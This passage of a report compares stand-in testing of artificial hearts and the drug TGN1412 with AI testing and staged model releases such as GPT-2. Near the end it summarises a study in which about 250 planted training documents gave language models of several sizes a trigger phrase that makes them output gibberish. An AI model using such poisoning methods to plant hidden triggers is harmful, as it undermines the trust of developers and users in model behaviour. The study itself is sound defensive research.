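In *Technological Opportunities and Barriers in the Development of Mechanical Circulatory Support Systems*, the Penn State engineer Rosenberg reported a similar pattern with an older, air-driven heart. Of 21 consecutive animals, nine died of mechanical failures, six of them because a flexible sac or diaphragm had torn. Calcium deposits and stress on the material caused the tears, which stopped after changes in drugs and design. The two animals that survived longest, for 275 and 353 days, died because they had outgrown their pumps.

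The calves' growth limited Abiomed's tests, as it had at Utah. Rosenberg estimated that a calf needs at least 70 millilitres of blood a minute for each kilogram of its weight. Abiomed's final design, the AbioCor, could pump at most 8 litres a minute, enough by this estimate for a calf of about 114 kg. The calves in its last round of tests already weighed 90 to 120 kg and could gain up to a kilogram a day. The practical solution was to add up months of testing from many young calves.

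### The AbioCor in patients

The AbioCor was the first total artificial heart to fit entirely inside the body. An electric motor drove fluid back and forth behind two flexible membranes, which pushed blood alternately to the lungs and to the rest of the body. Power passed through the unbroken skin from one coil to another, so there was no air tube along which germs could enter, and an implanted battery could run the heart for about an hour. Abiomed's *Form 10-K* (2000), its annual report to investors, states that the company had implanted the heart in about 40 calves since the start of 1998. The calves typically grew normally and could exercise on a treadmill.

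The last animal study before the human trial was short. It had to test at least five calves for 30 days each, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* (2006). Fourteen calves completed the 30 days, and their pumps and organs were generally free of clots.

FDA allowed the human trial in January 2001, before hearts that had started a fresh test in the autumn of 1999 could have run for the two years needed to meet NHLBI's threshold. They were also very unlikely to meet it later. Abiomed eventually ran 25 implantable systems on the bench, and they failed after 8 to 57 months, with an average of 21.6 months. Even if half of all such systems lasted two years, the chance that eight in a row would do so is only 0.4 percent. In the end, FDA accepted a reliability of 80 percent over one year, at 80 percent confidence.

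This was a reasonable compromise for the people in the trial, who had failure on both sides of the heart, could not have a transplant, and in their doctors' judgement had at least a 70 percent chance of dying within 30 days. A pump that would probably last a year was worth having for them, but it would have been a terrible choice for a patient who might live five years without it.

The Gray Sheet's *Abiomed* (2001) reported that FDA permitted five implants at first and gave the company 45 days to answer further questions. The full plan allowed up to 15 implants. According to a review memo by the FDA engineer Chen (2005), the trial would stop if none of the first five patients lived beyond 30 days, and after each group of five it could continue only if at least one patient in that group had survived for 60 days without significant complications.

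Such a gate stops only a very bad device. A group of five would pass about two times in three if each patient had a 20 percent chance of reaching 60 days in good condition, and about two times in five if each had a 10 percent chance. Four patients in the first group lived past 60 days. Only two in the second group did, and two others died during surgery or within a day of it, but the trial continued.

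Surgeons implanted 14 AbioCors between 2001 and 2004, all in men, mainly because the heart was too large for most women. Chen lists how long each man lived and why he died.

| Cause of death | Patients | Days of support |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 7 | 53, 56, 109, 142, 151, 164, 293 |
| Infection or organ failure | 3 | 86, 100, 115 |
| Failure of the heart | 2 | 146, 512 |
| Bleeding or a clot around the time of surgery | 2 | 0, 1 |

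The men lived an average of 138 days. Twelve of the 14 lived for more than 30 days, when their doctors had expected at most four to do so. Chen doubted that forecast because Abiomed had built its scoring system from the records of only 42 patients, many of whom were unlike the men in the trial, and nobody had properly validated it. But the doctors would have had to be very wrong to explain the result. If each man's true chance of living 30 days without the device had been 60 percent, at least 12 of the 14 would have lived that long only about one time in 25.

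Patients' quality of life during the extra time is harder to judge, because Abiomed did not measure it consistently and some patients were unwilling or unable to fill in the questionnaire. One man went home and another moved to a hotel near the hospital. Four made trips outside. The ninth patient never regained consciousness, and his family asked the doctors to stop after 53 days.

### The strokes

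Nine of the 12 men who survived surgery had strokes, 18 in all by the FDA's later count, or 0.29 per patient per month. At that rate, 14 calves observed for a month each should have had about four strokes. But half of the men's strokes were repeats, and counting only first strokes would lower the expected number to two or slightly more. The calves may have avoided strokes by luck, but more likely they differed from the patients in some way that affected their risk.

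One difference was that ten of the 12 men, unlike healthy calves, bled so easily that most of the time their doctors could not give them the recommended dose of anti-clotting medicine. As at Utah, clots in living calves were easy to overlook. In tests of Penn State's air-driven hearts, a clot killed only one animal in 21, yet researchers found signs of clotting and damaged organs in 13 of 24 calves.

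The other suspected cause was a small cage that Abiomed had put over each opening where blood entered the pump. In tests on calves, tissue from the heart's upper chambers had sometimes blocked these openings, and the cages were meant to hold it back. When the first patients died, autopsies showed clots at the base of some of the cage struts, where the struts had probably been pressing against tissue. The cages added to solve the calves' problem may well have caused strokes in patients. AI developers run a similar risk when they tune a safeguard to the failures they see in simulated tests.

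Abiomed took the cage out for the next six patients, but some of them also had strokes, perhaps partly because surgeons had to change their technique to fit the new part. The company then redesigned the cage and let surgeons choose, and the last three patients received the new version. Chen noted that there was no convincing way to test the redesign on the bench or in animals, which left implanting it in another patient as the only available test.

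These changes were humane, but they split an already tiny trial into groups of five, six and three patients with different hearts. FDA's 2006 summary attributes strokes in three of the first five men to contact between the cage and tissue. It says that after the change, all five men who could not take enough anti-clotting medicine had strokes, and the two who could had none. Chen had looked at much the same patients a year earlier and thought the data too limited to link the strokes to either design. That caution seems right, since seven patients are too few to separate the effects of the cage, the surgery and the drugs.

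NHLBI's bench test could not have revealed the risk of the strokes that killed half of the patients, because it ran the hearts in salt water, and running all eight for ten years instead of two would not have changed that. The calf test might have revealed the risk, because it required months of operation with blood, but only if the calves had been as prone to bleeding and clotting as the men.

### Two pump failures

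The bench tests were much better at predicting how the machine itself would fail. The main kinds of failure in the tests were worn bearings, worn membranes and leaks of fluid into the sealed parts. The first two later occurred in patients.

Tom Christerson, the second patient, lived for 512 days, until a membrane in the heart wore through after about 51 million beats. Engineers had seen the same wear in bench tests and expected it after about a year and a half. Christerson's doctors offered him a replacement, but he declined. NHLBI's two-year test was well suited to catching this fault, which a one-year standard would miss. Abiomed's *AbioCor FAQ* (2010) still described the membrane material as durable enough to beat 100,000 times a day "for many years".

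The other failure came much earlier, on day 146, when the thirteenth patient's heart stopped without warning. None of the 25 systems on the bench had failed so soon. The surgeons had used scans of his chest to predict where the heart would sit, but it ended up further from the predicted position than in any other patient, and too little blood flowed in. To compensate, the doctors reduced the flow on the right side, but the left side then filled slowly and had less time to empty. The control system ran the motor faster in response, which wore out a bearing. The engineers knew that bearings could fail, but their rig had not reproduced the combination of position, blood flow and software that made this one fail so soon.

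FDA noted that 10 of the 12 hearts, or 83 percent, had run without failure, and called this consistent with the one-year bench result. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because most patients died too early to test how long their hearts would last, as most of Abiomed's calves had. Only one of the 12 men lived for a year, and only five hearts were still running on day 146, when the bearing failed.

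### Approval and abandonment

FDA and Abiomed had planned to follow the first study with a larger one at more hospitals, but they dropped the plan because patients were enrolling so slowly. In September 2004, Abiomed instead applied for a humanitarian device exemption, a route to market for devices that treat conditions affecting fewer than 4,000 Americans a year. The applicant has to show that the device's probable benefit outweighs its risk, taking other treatments into account, but does not have to prove that the device works.

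FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 in June 2005, with one abstention, that the AbioCor did not meet even this standard. They worried about the strokes, about whether every patient had needed a total artificial heart, and about the poor evidence on quality of life. Abiomed then sent more information and proposed a new plan for managing anti-clotting drugs. FDA approved the heart in September 2006. It conceded that nobody could say definitively whether the patients' quality of life had been adequate, but gave weight to patients and relatives who had valued the chance to share important family events.

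The approval also relied on repairs that had little evidence to support them. To slow the wear on the membranes, Abiomed had tightened its control over how much fluid went into the pump. Chen wrote in 2005 that no data convincingly showed this had solved the problem. A year later, the FDA said it believed Abiomed's changes would improve the heart's durability. A strict design freeze would have required Abiomed to repeat the reliability test on the modified heart.

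FDA planned to show its advisers the results of the first ten patients treated after approval, but fewer than ten were ever treated. The heart cost $250,000, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Approves First Artificial Implantable Heart*, and very few people qualified for it. DAIC's *Abiomed Receives HDE Supplement Approval for Artificial Heart* (2008) reported that FDA approved upgrades to the system in January 2008. Only one more patient is known to have received an AbioCor, in 2009. Abiomed had hoped that a smaller successor, the AbioCor II, would be used more widely. It was supposed to last five years, but it never reached patients, and the company had abandoned the project by 2015.

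## CardioWest and BiVACOR: human trials that widen in steps

After the last permanent implant of the Jarvik-7 in 1985, surgeons kept implanting it as a bridge to transplant. This use was less demanding because slow faults had less time to appear, and a transplant could replace the device if it began to cause trouble.

*Total Artificial Hearts* covers 186 temporary recipients, most of whom had Jarvik hearts. Nine percent of the 186 had a clot that travelled through the bloodstream, which can cause a stroke. Three of the five permanent recipients had strokes. The groups differed in other ways, but the temporary recipients' shorter time on the device probably explains part of the gap. The machine itself also did well. One hospital used 40 Jarvik hearts over three years and had to replace only one valve.

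FDA nevertheless withdrew the heart's exemption in 1990 because it objected to the production and quality control of the manufacturer, Symbion. Good results in patients predict how the next heart will perform only if the factory builds it the same way. Surgeons outside the United States kept using the heart. By early 1991, Penn State's was the only total artificial heart that FDA still allowed American surgeons to try as a temporary support.

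### The CardioWest trial

The Jarvik design returned in the 1990s under the name CardioWest. Copeland, the Tucson surgeon who had implanted the Phoenix heart, led a ten-year trial of the CardioWest as a bridge to transplant. Bagley (2026) reports in *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* that 79 percent of the patients with the device survived to transplant, compared with 46 percent of a control group. Those figures represent 64 of 81 patients and 16 of 35, respectively.

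Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. Given their size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 52 percentage points. The weakness is that Copeland's team used historical controls (patients who had met the same entry criteria but had not received the heart) instead of assigning patients to the two groups at random. Any other difference between the groups could therefore have contributed to the result. For example, general care may have improved in the meantime, or donor hearts may have arrived at a different pace.

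Surgeons may also decline to operate on someone who looks too weak to survive, but a control group drawn from records can still include similar patients. If ten of the 35 controls were that weak and all ten died, then 16 of the other 25 reached transplant, or 64 percent. Excluding the ten would shrink the gap between the groups from 33 points to 15.

Only a very large bias could explain the whole gap. Allowing for chance, the true survival rate with the device was probably at least 68 percent. If the device had been useless, about two in three similar patients would have reached transplant without it, but fewer than half of the controls did. This was better evidence than the AbioCor trial produced, because that trial could compare its results only with doctors' forecasts. A randomised trial would have been better still, but it would have meant withholding the pump from dying patients chosen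 at random.

Survival to transplant also overstates how many lives the device saves, because a pump does not add to the supply of donor hearts. American surgeons performed only 4,636 heart transplants in 2024, according to BiVACOR's *A heart being developed to outlast the body*. When a pump keeps one patient alive long enough to receive a heart, somebody else on the list may wait longer or die. The gain across all patients on the list is therefore smaller than 33 in 100, although the patient with the pump clearly benefits.

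FDA approved the heart in 2004, only as a bridge to transplant. This was a narrower use than in the first trial, which began with permanent implants, the most demanding use. SynCardia, which now makes the heart, later offered a portable driver that lets patients leave hospital. According to Bagley, nearly 2,000 people have received some version of the heart since the 1980s.

The permitted use has not widened to match. Mayo Clinic's *A Study of the SynCardia Temporary Total Artificial Heart* describes a later trial that tested the device as a permanent treatment and is now closed to new patients at that hospital. But MTPConnect's *Advancing a Next-Generation Total Artificial Heart for Long-Term Use* (2026) still described existing total artificial hearts as approved only for short-term use. Support lasts months on average, so even 2,000 patients provide limited evidence about what happens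 after several years.

### Why the sickest patients go first

The CardioWest figures also show why a dangerous device can be a reasonable choice for a dying patient. Taken at face value, they imply that 54 of 100 people like the controls would die before a transplant, compared with 21 of 100 people with the device. If surgeons implanted the same pump in 100 people whose illness would kill only five of them in that time, and 21 still died, the pump would have caused 16 additional deaths. Healthier people would probably survive the operation more often, but the pump would have to be far safer before it helped them.

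The same comparison explains why a first human trial can begin with little evidence. After animal tests, doctors might know only that the risk of death with a new heart is between 20 and 80 percent. That is enough to justify an implant in someone with a 90 percent chance of dying soon without it, but they would need to know much more before implanting one in someone with a 30 percent chance.

Testing on very sick patients makes the device hard to judge. Barney Clark's lungs and kidneys were failing, so his death revealed little about how long his pump could have run. People close to death may also agree to almost anything, which weakens their consent as a safeguard. A patient's desperate condition can justify a risk to that patient, but not to a bystander.

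### BiVACOR before its first patient

BiVACOR, a company founded by the Australian engineer Daniel Timms, has designed an artificial heart in which a single disc spins between two chambers. Vanes on one side of the disc push blood to the lungs, and vanes on the other side push it to the rest of the body. Magnets hold the disc in place without contact. The device has no valves like the one that broke in Clark, and no membranes or bearings like those that failed in two AbioCor patients.

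The idea grew partly out of failures in animal experiments. Surgeons in Houston had spent more than eight years replacing animals' hearts with two separate spinning pumps. Only 30 of 68 animals lived more than a week. According to Bagley, the worst problem was that small clots, which form naturally in the veins, jammed the right pump. Timms designed the right side of his disc to let such clots through.

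His team then printed dozens of disc and housing shapes and tested them on the bench with real blood, which better reproduces conditions in the body than the salt water used in the federal reliability tests. Computer models guided the work but often failed to predict how a design would behave.

After about 40 successful animal implants, regulators asked for five animals in a row to survive for 30 days, and the team achieved this. *The Total Artificial Heart*, a 2025 historical review, mentions several versions of the heart, so the earlier animals had not all carried the same one. If the team made only five attempts, five survivors show with 95 percent confidence that the survival rate is at least 55 percent. The test is much easier to pass if a team may keep trying until five animals in a row survive. A heart with a 70 percent survival rate would have only a 17 percent chance of passing with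 the first five animals, but a 73 percent chance of producing such a run somewhere in 20 animals.

### Five patients in hospital

The FDA allowed a human trial of the BiVACOR heart in November 2023. Barrie's *BiVACOR wins IDE to start first-in-human study for artificial heart* reported a plan to start with three patients, with ten hospitals as possible sites. The first phase ultimately had five patients at four hospitals. All five had severe failure on both sides of the heart and faced imminent death.

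The first patient, a 58-year-old man in Houston, received the heart on 9 July 2024 and a donor heart eight days later (Texas Heart Institute, 2024). His surgeons therefore learned little about the pump's durability, but they did learn how it responded to exercise. Joseph Rogers, the trial's lead investigator, said in Healio's *Q&A* (2024) that it moved 8 to 9 litres of blood a minute at rest and up to 12 when the man walked, without any change to its settings. The AbioCor could pump at most 8 litres a minute.

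The other four implants followed by November. The patients stayed in hospital with the device for up to a month, and all five received transplants and went home, according to Cardiovascular News' *First phase of BiVACOR early feasibility study completed*. The company reported no strokes or other complications. Most of the public evidence comes from people with a stake in the device. William Cohn, a surgeon on the project, is BiVACOR's chief medical officer, and the Texas Heart Institute owns part of the company.

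Even if the results were exactly as reported, they could not show that the new heart causes fewer strokes than the AbioCor. At the AbioCor's rate of 0.29 strokes per patient per month, five patients supported for a full month each would have had one or two strokes on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been nearly one in four. These patients had less than five months of support between them, so the chance of seeing none would have been even higher.

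In December 2024 BiVACOR announced that the FDA had agreed to let it add 15 more patients to its trial. Five good outcomes are compatible with a rate of serious harm as high as 45 percent, and at that rate about seven of the next 15 patients would be seriously harmed. Expanding the trial was defensible only because these patients had no better option.

### The first patient to go home

By then a sixth person had received the heart, a man in his forties who had surgery at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney on 22 November 2024. ANZCTR's *BiVACOR® Total Artificial Heart Clinical Feasibility Study (Australian Study)* (2024), the trial's entry in a public register, describes the main difference from the American study: Australian patients may go home when their doctors think they are well enough, while American patients must stay in hospital. Under the plan, patients are expected to receive a transplant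 about six months after the implant and may be followed for up to 24 months.

The Sydney patient left hospital in early February 2025, the first person in the world to do so with this heart, according to Monash University's *Australia’s first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success*. He received a donor heart on 6 March, after only about a month at home. MTPConnect says he spent 105 days in the community, but that is roughly the whole time from implant to transplant.

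The Australian trial also selects its patients more carefully than the early heart trials did. It excludes people who can't take anti-clotting drugs, a group that included most of the men who survived AbioCor surgery. It also excludes anyone who has had a stroke in the past three months or whose other illnesses would probably kill them within two years. This makes the device safer to test and its effects easier to see, but the results will apply less well to the patients left out. The trial has no control group and, according to its register entry, will not have statistical significance.

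Two later Australian patients died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their implants. Bagley reports that an independent review pointed to the management of blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs rather than the device. That distinction helps an engineer looking for a fault in the pump, but it matters less to patients, who need the drugs because of the pump and face the risks of both. Some of the American patients may have received their transplants too soon for a similar problem to appear.

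### Four ways to widen a trial

The histories of these hearts show that exposure in a human trial can grow in four separate ways.

| Heart | Patients | Time on the device | Where patients lived | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvik-7, 1982–85 | 5 | 10 to 620 days | Mostly in hospital | Permanent |
| AbioCor, 2001–04 | 14 | Up to 512 days | Mostly in hospital | Permanent |
| CardioWest, now SynCardia | 81 in the main trial, many more since | Months on average | In hospital, later also at home | Bridge to transplant |
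| BiVACOR, United States | 5, with permission for 15 more | Up to a month | In hospital | Bridge to transplant |
| BiVACOR, Australia | At least 3 | About 104 days for the first | At home once well enough | Bridge to transplant |

Adding patients helps to reveal rare harms, and supporting them for longer reveals harms that develop slowly. Patients who go home face other risks, because they have to charge the batteries, take the right dose of medicine and notice the symptoms of a stroke that a nurse might spot within minutes. Widening the permitted use brings in patients who have better alternatives, or patients who will stay dependent on the pump because no transplant is planned. Limited releases of AI models involve similar choices about who may use a model and what it may do.

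If several of these change at once and a patient dies, doctors will struggle to tell which change was responsible. The Sydney patient's doctors partly separated the changes. He lived with the heart under observation for about ten weeks, longer than any of the Americans had, before he took it home.

A trial that has permission to widen may not do so soon. DAIC's *Artificial Heart Receives Breakthrough Device Designation from FDA* (2025) said the 15 additional American patients would start later that year. In March 2026 Bagley still expected their implants in the coming months. The Texas Heart Institute's *BiVACOR (NCT06174103)* listed the study as open to new patients that summer, but at the start of December the company's website still listed five patients. The breakthrough designation gives BiVACOR faster access to FDA's reviewers, but it is not an approval and covers the heart only as a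 bridge to transplant.

Cohn hopes the device will eventually do better than a transplant, and BiVACOR is designing it to last more than 20 years. With MTPConnect's support, the company has built a smaller external controller for long-term use, so future patients may depend on equipment that the first five did not test. The floating disc may well avoid the wear that stopped earlier pumps, but clots and bleeding harmed more of the earlier patients than wear did. The Sydney patient's 104 days provide very little evidence about the risk of clots or bleeding over 20 years.

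## TGN1412: animal tests that did not predict harm to volunteers

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in a London trial of the drug TGN1412. The trial's designers relied on tests in monkeys, which had tolerated a dose 500 times higher than the one given to the volunteers. Within a day, all six men who received the drug were in intensive care. The volunteers stood to gain little except a fee, so only a tiny risk would have been acceptable, whereas the first people to receive artificial hearts were dying and even a dangerous pump could improve their chances.

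### The drug and the monkeys

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that attaches to one particular target. The German company TeGenero developed it to act on T cells, white blood cells that help direct the body's defences. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one when its main receptor recognises something foreign and another through a second receptor called CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone, regardless of what each cell recognises. Immunologists call such an antibody a superagonist.

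TeGenero intended the antibody for two uses. It might multiply working T cells in patients with a common form of leukaemia, who have too few of them. In autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, it might favour regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. A matching antibody had done this in rats and eased their symptoms, according to St. Clair (2008), a commentary on the trial.

This preference for regulatory cells was puzzling, because many other T cells carry CD28 too. The antibody's inventors proposed that it first activates all of them, and that the ordinary T cells then release a substance that helps the regulatory ones multiply and suppress the rest. The immunologist Peter Lachmann writes in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) that this idea should have prompted some caution, because it depends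 on a balance between cell types that one species might reach more easily than another.

TeGenero chose macaque monkeys for its safety tests because the antibody attached well to their CD28 but poorly to rodent CD28. The monkeys received 5 or 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a week for four weeks. Their T cells multiplied temporarily, as intended, and none of the monkeys fell ill.

The one mild warning was a rise in the monkeys' blood levels of two cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to activate one another. The levels rose about 9-fold at the lower dose and 18-fold at the higher. In patients, an older antibody had caused a cytokine storm, a large release of these proteins that can damage organs. But the two cytokines most associated with severe inflammation did not rise in the monkeys, and TeGenero judged the risk of a storm to be low.

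### How TeGenero chose the first dose

Sims reconstructs the choice of dose in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for a British industry taskforce. TeGenero started from 50 mg/kg, the highest dose that had not harmed the monkeys. Adjusting for body surface area gave a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg, and the customary tenfold safety factor reduced that to 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose an even lower dose, 0.1 mg/kg.

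This looks cautious until one asks how many CD28 receptors the antibody would occupy. If *C* is the concentration of antibody in the blood plasma and *K* is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, the occupied share is roughly

*C* / (*C* + *K*)

Sims puts *K* at 1.88 nanomoles per litre. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg gives a 70 kg man with 2.5 litres of plasma an initial concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, ten times *K*. The table applies the same formula to the other doses.

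| Dose (mg/kg) | Origin of the figure | CD28 receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Highest dose harmless to monkeys | 99.98% |
| 16 | Human equivalent of that dose | 99.9% |
| 1.6 | After a tenfold safety factor | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | Dose in the trial | 91% |
| 0.003 | Lowest dose likely to make human T cells multiply, judging by laboratory tests of a parent antibody | 23% |
| 0.001 | Dose chosen to occupy at most a tenth of the receptors | 9% |

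Cutting the dose 500-fold lowered the occupied share of receptors by only nine percentage points, and even a 5,000-fold cut would have left about half occupied. High occupancy may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 switched its receptor on, and Sims suggests that a first dose of such a drug should usually occupy less than 10 percent. The formula gives only an estimate, but *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported a measured share of about 45 to 80 percent at the trial dose, still far above that limit.

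### Ten minutes apart

The British medicines regulator and a local ethics committee approved the trial. The committee asked about the volunteers' pay and tuberculosis screening, and found the information sheet too technical. The final version no longer mentioned cytokine release. According to the Royal Statistical Society, neither body questioned the plan to dose eight people within about two hours.

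Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gave the first infusion at 8:00 and started another every ten minutes. Two of the eight men received salt water. The other six received TGN1412, the last of them at 9:00, about when the first man could have been expected to feel ill. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. All six men had back pain within 95 minutes. Fever, vomiting or diarrhoea, and falling blood pressure followed.

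An outside laboratory was to analyse the men's blood eight hours after the infusions, so the trial doctors had no results as the reaction developed. Twelve hours after his infusion, one man could no longer get enough oxygen and needed a ventilator. The hospital's intensive care unit admitted him and, by the sixteenth hour, the other five. All six had lung and kidney damage and abnormal blood clotting. They spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care and all survived, though the most seriously ill man was left with dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

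St. Clair points out that a longer wait after the first infusion would have spared the other five volunteers. Two hours would probably have been enough, given how soon the back pain began, and would have delayed the trial by a morning.

Inspectors found nothing wrong with the batch or the way Parexel had administered it. The number of monkeys tested was not the problem either. All six men given the drug were harmed, so the true rate of harm at this dose was almost certainly above 60 percent. If monkeys had reacted as people do, testing a handful would have revealed the danger.

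### Why the monkeys stayed well

Early explanations focused on the receptor. St. Clair cited a difference of four amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, between the outer parts of human and macaque CD28. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) contradicts this. The researchers sequenced CD28 from 25 monkeys and found the outer part identical to the human one. TGN1412 also attached to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not show the calcium signal that should follow. TeGenero had chosen macaques because of this similar binding, but was wrong to expect the same response.

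The leading explanation now concerns effector memory T cells, which react quickly to a germ they have encountered before. In people these cells keep CD28 on their surface, but in macaques they lose it as they mature. In the macaques, TGN1412 therefore could not bind to the type of cell that releases most of the cytokines in people. Most of a macaque's other T cells do carry CD28, so T cells still multiplied and the drug appeared to be working normally.

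Tests on laboratory rodents would have missed the danger for a different reason. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* (2016) notes that these animals live in such clean conditions that they never develop these memory cells. When the researchers gave TGN1412 to mice carrying human immune cells, it did trigger the release of human cytokines.

The evidence for this explanation is good, but it comes from cells and mice, and the explanation may be incomplete. *Beyond Body Weight* (2026), a review of how researchers scale doses from animals to people, treats it as settled. But *Living in LALA land?* (2024) argues that researchers had underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which must bind to separate receptors before the T cell responds. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* (2018)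 adds that T cells need recent contact with other cells in the body's tissues before they can react to TGN1412, so T cells circulating in human blood do not react to it.

That last finding means a simple test on human blood could have been as falsely reassuring as the monkey tests. In *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, Stebbings and colleagues (2007) got a strong reaction from human white blood cells by first drying the antibody onto a laboratory plate. Monkey cells did not react the same way. So a suitable test was technically possible before the trial, but someone would have had to suspect that the way the antibody came into contact with the cells mattered.

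### New rules for first doses

A government panel led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations in December 2006 (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued guidance in 2007 and revised it in 2017.

The main change to dosing was to consider the smallest dose expected to have a measurable effect in people, as well as the largest dose harmless to animals. Researchers estimate the human dose from tests on human cells and from calculations like the one above. For TGN1412, Sims estimates 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

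Duff's panel also wanted one person to receive the first dose alone, with enough time for a reaction to appear before anyone else was treated (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The right interval depends on the drug, though researchers often wait at least a day. The Royal Statistical Society asked trial designers to justify the interval and to say how long safety-related laboratory results would take. It also wanted healthy volunteers kept out of high-risk trials. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) covers stopping a trial, reviewing safety data as they arrive and deciding when to move to the next dose.

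TGN1412 itself provides some of the best evidence that a lower dose helps. BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) reports that a Russian company renamed the drug TAB08 and put it through a new first-stage trial in 2013 without adverse effects. The volunteers received very low doses, and *In or out of control* describes a rise in a cytokine associated with regulatory T cells, the effect TeGenero had wanted.

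Other developers have used the new method with varied results. For an antibody against brain tumours, it gave a first dose 1,040 times lower than the dose based on animal data, which already included a tenfold safety factor (*First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma*). For another cancer antibody, the two methods nearly agreed: the new method gave 4.9 billionths of a gram per kilogram and the animal-based method gave 3.2 (*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*). A very large gap between the two doses may mean that the animals respond differently from people, so it is worth investigating.

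A safe first dose does not make later doses safe. Sims warns that a trial must eventually reach doses that have an effect, and that some drugs go from almost no effect to a full effect over a narrow range of doses. In 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a French trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that slows the breakdown of cannabis-like substances in the body. Researchers had already tested related drugs in people. The volunteer had taken repeated doses at a higher level than earlier groups received, so a cautious first dose could not have saved him. His death led to the 2017 revision.

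Deaths in first-stage trials are too rare to show whether the reforms work. *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* gives a figure of 12 reported deaths worldwide in 50 years, five of them possibly due to the drug. At a rate of one such death a decade, more than a third of decades would have none even if the reforms had no effect.

Staggered dosing also protects people only from harm that appears within the waiting period. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had seemed safe in several animal species at 100 times the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients treated for two or four weeks had found no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, in 1993, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for all patients, but seven more fell ill and five patients died. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the harm to a transporter protein found only in humans. Yet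 Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, describes a later experiment in which infected woodchucks given the drug seemed well for eight weeks and began to sicken from the twelfth. The original animal tests may therefore have missed the harm partly because they were too short.

### Safety margins on the wrong scale

An animal can match people on everything researchers measure and still differ in the mechanism that causes harm. The same can be true of a calf used to test an artificial heart, a simulated workplace used to test an AI, or any other stand-in. A larger safety margin gives little protection in such cases. TeGenero based its margin on the dose in milligrams per kilogram, but the danger depended on which cells carried the receptor and how many receptors the antibody occupied.

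AI researchers face a similar choice of scale when they test small models to learn about large ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who plant documents in a model's training text. The planted documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

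The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Results from the small models were therefore a good guide to the number of documents needed for the large ones. Someone who had measured the danger as a share of the text would have expected the largest models to withstand more than 5,000 documents. The figure of 250 may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger, or for behaviour more dangerous than producing gibberish.

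## The limited releases of frontier models in 2026

OpenAI used small models to learn about a large one as early as 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. GPT-2 could continue a text in coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of them OpenAI staff, give the schedule in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

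OpenAI restricted how capable a model people could use, but not how many people could use it, since anyone could download each version once it was released. The heart trials did not expand in this way, because surgeons had no reason to start with a weak pump.

### What nine months of GPT-2 revealed

Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted most of it. This was reassuring about unskilled troublemakers but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, much less so about governments and organised criminals, who do not usually announce their plans on public forums.

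Researchers at Cornell University, who had private access to the unreleased versions, learned more. They showed people hand-picked fake news stories written by the model. Readers found the stories from the 355-million version credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75 percent, similar to the score for real New York Times articles. A follow-up study without the hand-picking found that the step from 774 million weights to 1.5 billion made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. This was a decent reason to release the largest version, since it would add little to what people could already do. But the Cornell researchers would have learned the same thing if OpenAI had published none of the models.

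Results from the small versions could also be misleading. A simple program could tell the smallest version's writing from human writing with 88 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 74 percent for the largest version. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Detectors trained on text from smaller versions generally did worse on text from larger ones. OpenAI later built a better detector that was about 95 percent accurate on the full model's text.

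When OpenAI released the later versions of GPT-2, it gave three reasons: it had found minimal evidence of misuse, people were using the smaller versions for worthwhile things, and its partners' research had been informative. It said that examples of misuse would affect the timing of its decisions, but it did not say how much misuse would have stopped the next release. It also could not stop other people from building the same thing. A group at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that this was feasible.

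### Security teams first

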